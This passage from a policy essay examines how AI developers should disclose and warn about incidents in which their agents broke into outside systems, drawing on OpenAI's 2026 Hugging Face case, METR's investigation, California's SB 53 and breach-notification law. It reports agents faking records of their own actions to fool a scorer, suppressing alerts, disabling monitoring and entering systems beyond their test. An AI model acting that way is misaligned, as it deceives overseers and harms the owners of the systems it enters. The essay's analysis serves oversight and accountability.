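METR published some of that evidence on 26 August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and that roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained faked entries. This considerably strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle it, because the fakes were small experiments and the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. A lawyer could argue that a scorer isn't one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

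The second element requires the deception to happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably qualifies. OpenAI had designed the test to measure whether models could exploit weaknesses in software it had assigned to them but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not whether the models would attack a real company. On this reading, a test being under way doesn't by itself exclude the incident, as KQED's summary suggests.

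Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the attack injured nobody and its financial cost was limited. It showed that agents could break into a well-defended company without human direction, but almost any improvement in AI could make some future disaster more likely. OpenAI itself called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". These phrases would help someone arguing that the risk had materially increased, although a company's wording in a blog post doesn't decide a legal question.

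The emergency office's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it wasn't the only reasonable one. The timing also shows a problem with the law. If SB 53's 15-day deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a report would have been due by 4 August. METR published its evidence about faked records three weeks later. OpenAI had the underlying records earlier, but state officials didn't, so they relied on the company's judgement of whether the incident qualified. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty exists to produce such information and shouldn't depend on someone already having it.

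A later case looks closer to the legal definition. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Whether the case demonstrated enough additional risk is again debatable. The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are confidential.

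A report on Hugging Face would have been confidential too, and the office would have had no duty to share it with the victims. At the same August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI released information about the Hugging Face attack in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were pressing for details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. The company promised a technical report but gave no publication date. It posted updates on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, and published the report on 26 August.

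The report is detailed and includes some embarrassing facts, such as the decision in June not to stop the test, but OpenAI still chose how much to reveal. For example, it identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1", so that service's users can't tell from the report that agents had used an account there. In its July update, OpenAI had said that agents got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners, but didn't say whether anyone would tell the account holders.

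Reuters reported that OpenAI knew about the German wiki incident for weeks and kept quiet while it was under pressure over Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That reason makes some sense if disclosure is meant to teach researchers how agents misbehave, since another similar case adds little. But the wiki's owner needs to know about the incident regardless of how many other websites agents have entered.

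OpenAI then promised standards for reporting such incidents. It had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). It had published 27 by the time California sued a month later. The company had also acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

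OpenAI published at most a third of the cases. The others may have been trivial, and the count depends on what OpenAI and the state mean by losing control. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't judge that choice without a list of the rest.

### METR's investigation

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They read internal messages and records that outsiders could not otherwise have obtained. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

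OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
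7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The list of questions doesn't include whom the company told about the attack, or when. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure, or how well the company had investigated and fixed it. METR didn't examine whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

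METR could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR needed that access because there were more than a thousand very long records, too many for its researchers to read in six days. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its main conclusions.

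These admissions make the report more trustworthy, since a reader can see where it might be wrong. OpenAI also deserves some credit for supplying a much larger set of records after METR complained that the first set, of about 285, was incomplete. The report provides good evidence about the agents but very little about the company. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. METR wants fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to a model's training and judge whether the developer's remedies will work. It thinks such investigations could take weeks or months, according to the news site The Decoder.

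### Journalists and the courts

Reporters and researchers could expose the German wiki case without OpenAI's permission because the agents had left public traces. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that new data connected OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. Some of the activity appeared on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The agents had also left one user's access key in a public log, so that user urgently needed to be told.

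OpenAI couldn't redact these findings, so they are a valuable check on its own list. But this method works only if an agent has touched something public and somebody thinks to look there. A break-in at a hospital's private network, for example, would leave no edit history for a volunteer to study.

State officials investigated using powers that journalists lack. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Iowa's Attorney General joined a coalition of states that also demanded transparency from the company. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

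The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from the complaint. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and the Attorney General chose the facts that helped his case. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had been transparent and had cooperated with the state.

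The subpoenas may have obtained the most important number, but OpenAI still controlled most of the details behind it. A judge could order the company to hand over its records but keep some of them confidential, so a successful lawsuit won't necessarily give the public a full list of victims.

Bonta is suing under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The penalties are $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, but a judge can also order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. Public-nuisance law is suited to cases where the affected people are scattered because it protects rights that a community shares. The Attorney General can act for people who don't know whether an agent has been in their systems and would have trouble suing on their own.

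### Finding victims from records

The known victims include a platform for AI developers, an Australian government portal and a nearly abandoned German wiki. No one could have identified them in advance from a map of the area around OpenAI's offices or data centres. The complaint suggests that any product or service that relies on a computer system or the internet could be at risk from another such incident. This is a lawyer's broad claim, but it is hard to define a narrower group at risk that would have included the wiki.

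An earlier incident, rather than distance, made Hugging Face easier to predict as a target. In May, an agent that needed a missing file guessed that it came from Hugging Face and used somebody's exposed credentials to look for it there. If OpenAI had understood its own records at the time, it could have warned Hugging Face two months before the attack. Developers could perhaps identify other likely targets by asking where an agent would look for help with a test, though nobody would have predicted DSEwiki this way.

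After an incident, an AI company may be able to identify victims more precisely than a chemical company can, because an agent's records can show which websites and accounts it used, while a factory has no record of which houses its gas entered. OpenAI used such records to find the four other accounts. METR found that most of the records it received were missing a little activity and that agents had faked some entries. Even so, a developer with such records can send each victim a specific notice without estimating who was nearby.

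The notices came days or months after the break-ins. That delay was tolerable because none of the incidents caused mass harm. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, and Hugging Face found that agents had accessed five customer datasets. The incidents therefore can't show whether a warning would reach people during an attack that was shutting down hospitals, or whether they would know what to do. They also didn't test SB 53's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents.

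The incidents also cannot show which developer's agents are the most dangerous, because a company that looks hard for break-ins and publishes them will seem to have a worse record than one that does neither. When KQED examined the problem in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed a case.

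## Proposals for informing and protecting a worldwide public

On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive said AI companies should be forced to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had supported the law only after the governor signed it.

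OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such a rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and nobody would have had to prove deception or a rise in catastrophic risk. It might not have covered the German wiki, because posting on a public website doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential.

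Pranav Dixit of Business Insider doubted OpenAI's motives, pointing out that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. Neither complaint is a reason to reject the amendment.

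The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and California doesn't seem to have acted on it before the session ended. Instead, on 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes, including widening the definition of "critical safety incident" to cover the kinds of loss of control that companies had recently reported.

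The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The recommendations don't bind anyone yet, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

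The shorter deadline alone would have changed little in July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of linking its agents to the attack. The wider definition matters more, since it could cover cases that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks. But the reporting changes that CalMatters lists concern reports to government agencies, and none would require a developer to warn the owner of a system that the developer's agent had entered.

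### Publishing more to everyone

Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, because governments have few staff to look for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations SB 53 built on, therefore favours disclosure to the public in many cases. Another reason it gives, which applies especially to AI, is that people can lower their own risk in a car by wearing a seat belt, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely, and those effects cross borders.

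Developers disclose least about what happens after release. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, they scored an average of 15 percent for information on their models' effects and 47 percent for information on risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that companies hosting models could publish regular figures on how many people use them. A breakdown of these figures by country and industry could show a health ministry in Nairobi how much local hospitals depended on a model with a known weakness, which a system card can't do.

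The main objection is that publication can become a substitute for change, which some scholars call "transparency washing". A company might publish hundreds of pages about its risks and change nothing. The report responds that many groups can use public information to hold a company to account, and that somebody should have a concrete plan for analysing it and using it to make decisions.

The call for a plan is the stronger part of the reply. SB 53 requires publication but doesn't specify what officials should do when a published risk assessment is worrying, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

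The report also advised defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that too many minor reports wouldn't hide the important ones, and then reviewing the definition. That was sensible, but in 2026 the narrow definition seems to have excluded some of the events officials most needed to hear about.

### Giving the detail to those who can act on it

An incident report is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. Arnold and Llerena propose sending incident information to governors, legislators and the federal government, and sharing some of it with close American allies. They would also let governments pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies, since one software flaw can affect many companies.

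Arnold and Llerena also want incident reports to contain more than state laws now require. They would ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, and how quickly it told the people affected. To avoid distracting staff during an emergency, the company could send a simple notice first and the details after it had dealt with the incident.

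Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar division for models that companies use internally. The public would get summaries of, for example, the kinds of work the models do and how their abilities differ from those of models on sale. Regulators and trusted outside experts would get more sensitive information, which might include how long a model works without human direction or what share of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

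People with this kind of access can find problems that no reader of a summary would. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

The obvious objection is that the public can't tell whether the officials and experts who receive confidential information act on it. Arnold and Llerena partly accept this. They say outside experts who analysed the Hugging Face attack in public asked many of the most useful questions. They recommend that policymakers keep such discussions public where possible, but officials would still choose what to release.

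Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Sharing reports only with allies wouldn't meet that need, because agents can enter computers in any country with an internet connection.

Governments cannot count on companies to volunteer information about serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that OpenAI had formal incident-response plans, but found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

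### Withholding what could help attackers

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if published. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how to handle such information about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They told the US government about the weaknesses.

On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause their cryptography research, but the statement didn't announce a pause.

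The case for withholding a method of breaking encryption is strong, because an attacker might use it the same day, while a bank could need months to replace its encryption. It is stronger than the case for the 1999 limits on chemical accident data. That data could help a plant's neighbours prepare, but the mathematics of an attack would hardly help an ordinary bank customer, who can do little except install updates.

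The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If a hostile group finds a weakness that researchers have kept secret, the secrecy only keeps it from the people who need to repair their systems.

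Supporters of withholding can answer that a temporary restriction gives those people time to make repairs before everyone learns the method. That is a good answer if the companies tell the right people and set an end date. It also depends on trusting the companies' judgement that there is no immediate threat, which outsiders can't check without seeing the findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly favours publishing general information about risks while giving advance notice of a specific vulnerability to those who can fix it. It warns that keeping flaws secret indefinitely won't make AI secure.

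A company rarely needs to keep a whole incident secret to withhold the dangerous details. Hugging Face, for example, could tell users to replace their access tokens without giving instructions for repeating the attack.

### Outside checks and the power to stop

People can learn through disclosure that a model is dangerous without anyone having to fix it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

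These measures would protect people who never hear about them, which is a large advantage with a hazard such as an engineered pathogen.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). When the head of a leading company proposes rules, it is reasonable to worry that established companies will shape them to protect their own position. But that worry applies more to who writes and enforces the rules than to outside testing itself.

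Under California's November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, license auditors, and consider assigning them to companies rather than letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs so they would keep getting work. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, though they might still need the labs' cooperation.

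Others doubt that voluntary measures will work. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow the race told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. This supports compulsory rules, but rules in one country have the same weakness if the fastest developer is in another.

A shutdown also comes too late for people whose systems an agent has already entered. They still need to know what the agent took and which passwords to change.

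### Duties that find people through their records

Several existing laws and customs rely on records rather than distance to warn people at risk. These records, such as a customer list or a software maker's contact address, connect those people to the source of the danger.

**Personal-data breaches.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the main duty to report a breach on the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. Under Article 33, the controller must tell the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring these reports only for high-risk breaches.

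Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people whose data the breach exposed, without undue delay and in plain language, if the risk to them is high. The notice must include a contact, the likely consequences and the measures to limit the harm. If individual notices would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make an equally effective public announcement instead.

Some evidence suggests that such notices help, though it comes from the United States. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they passed notification laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) surveyed American adults and found that 62 percent of those notified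 had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. People seem more willing to act when a notice includes something easy to do.

Breach law would suit a case where an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records, because the hospital knows who its patients are. But the hospital has the duty to tell them, and it may not know about the break-in. The GDPR addresses a similar problem by requiring a contractor that handles an organisation's data to report any breach to that organisation without undue delay. Lawmakers could give AI developers the same duty towards the owner of any system their agents enter. The duty should apply even if the system held no personal data, since an agent can also damage a factory's controls or a wiki. Breach notices would help little with biological weapons or a newspaper's loss of readers, because nobody has a list of the people at risk.

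Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw first tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details once a fix is ready or after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, while the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. Most of this is custom rather than law, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. That duty was due to apply from September 2026.

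Makers have a reason to fix a flaw quickly if it may be made public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A fix protects only the users who install it, and the study doesn't show how many did.

Coordinated disclosure is the natural approach for flaws that AI agents discover, and OpenAI more or less followed it when it told JFrog about one in July. It could also cover weaknesses in AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a "jailbreak", a way of getting round one language model's safeguards, often works on others. It recommends a system for sending such findings to every affected company. The approach works less well when nobody can supply a fix. A developer can't repair copies of a model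 that people have already downloaded, and a software update can't make people immune to a pathogen.

**Dangerous products.** Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous must immediately inform consumers and the authorities. In a recall, it must directly contact all the affected buyers it can identify, without undue delay, and use other channels to reach the rest. The recall notice may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". In the United States, a company generally must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a possible serious hazard.

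Recalls work much better for products still in shops than for those already in people's homes. At a 2017 workshop, the commission said companies had corrected about 65 percent of recalled products overall, but only about 6 percent of those consumers had already bought. Many people never hear about a recall, and others don't bother to respond.

An AI company can change a model on its own servers without waiting for customers to return anything, and it has their email addresses. Product alerts would therefore suit problems such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a coding model inserting security flaws into its users' programs. They wouldn't reach the victims of the 2026 break-ins, who may never have been OpenAI's customers. The break-ins also involved some models that weren't on sale.

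### Channels between countries

The Aarhus Convention's ban on discrimination by nationality or domicile would be a good starting point for an international duty to warn, but no AI agreement has an equivalent. Most existing channels collect information about companies or past incidents.

In 2023, the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a voluntary reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage risks, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The shared questions make companies easier to compare than system cards do, but the companies are reporting on themselves, and a yearly description of how a company handles incidents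 won't alert anyone to a new incident.

Public databases record individual incidents. Anyone can submit cases to the editors of the AI Incident Database, and the cases they collect come mostly from news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to find reports in the press. Both databases are useful to researchers and campaigners because people anywhere can search them. But an incident normally has to reach the news before either database records it, so both are likely to miss an unnoticed break-in at a small clinic.

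*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a system's policy goal among seven features its designers should consider. The paper also counts events that could have caused harm but did not as incidents. These near misses are valuable in a database meant for learning, where there is time to describe them carefully. A warning system, by contrast, needs a list of recipients and a short deadline, and it has to send notices before all the facts are clear.

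The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to a warning system. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

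Without a deadline, a company could keep its promise to share an alert and still send it months late. Many countries, including Brazil and Kenya, already have national computer emergency response teams, which may be a better channel in the short term. These teams exchange warnings about cyberattacks and know which local organisations to contact. They would need help with incidents involving biology or the failure of a widely used AI service.

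### A worked case

Suppose that at nine o'clock on a Monday, staff at a Californian AI developer discover that an unreleased model has been entering outside systems for eleven days. The company was using the model to write research software. Its records list 40 internet addresses for those systems. Staff can identify the owners of 25, including a hospital in Recife and a software firm in Hamburg. Ten more belong to customers of a hosting company, and staff cannot trace the other five.

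The model copied files from the hospital and the software firm. It got in through an unknown flaw in a common file-transfer program. Nobody is hurt, and staff don't yet know whether the model tried to deceive them.

SB 53 as it stands might not require a report, because there has been no injury and nobody has established deception. The Hamburg firm would have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority if the copied files put people at risk, and Brazilian rules would generally give the hospital three business days. But both periods start only when the firm or hospital learns of the breach, so the patients in Recife may wait indefinitely for notice if the developer says nothing.

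The table shows what each proposal would add. Not all of the proposals' supporters have set deadlines, so the times given are suggestions, except for California's recommended 48 hours.

| Approach | Monday | Within a week | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish more to everyone | The developer announces that an internal model has entered outside systems and gives a contact address | It publishes the dates, the number of systems and advice on checking for intrusion | It publishes a full account, including any warnings it missed |
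| Give the detail to those who can act | The developer tells the 25 known owners which accounts and files the model reached, and asks the hosting company to alert its ten customers | California's emergency office gets a short report within 48 hours; response teams in the victims' countries get the addresses | Regulators get details of the model's instructions, its safeguards and the company's response |
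| Withhold what could help attackers | The file-transfer program's maker learns how the flaw works; owners learn how to protect themselves | The developer keeps the method out of public statements | The developer publishes the flaw after users have had time to install a fix |
| Require outside checks and a power to stop | The developer tells a regulator, which can order it to shut down the model | An independent examiner secures the records and looks for victims the company missed | The regulator decides whether the company can use the model again |

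The approaches conflict mainly over Monday's announcement. An early notice lets unidentified owners start checking their systems, but it could also prompt other attackers to look for the flaw. The developer can reduce that danger by withholding the program's name until its maker has a fix or temporary workaround. The developer shouldn't name the hospital publicly without asking, since it is more important for the patients to know about the breach than for everyone else to know which hospital was involved.

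None of this justifies delaying the private notices. The hospital can disconnect the affected server and change its passwords before anyone understands why the model behaved as it did. The notice should be in Portuguese and go to someone who can act on it, with a copy to Brazil's response team in case the hospital doesn't answer.

The five unidentified owners are harder to reach. The developer can publish the times of the intrusions and the addresses from which its model connected, so that these owners can search their own records. It can also send this information to national response teams, which may recognise a local clinic from an address that staff in California could not identify.
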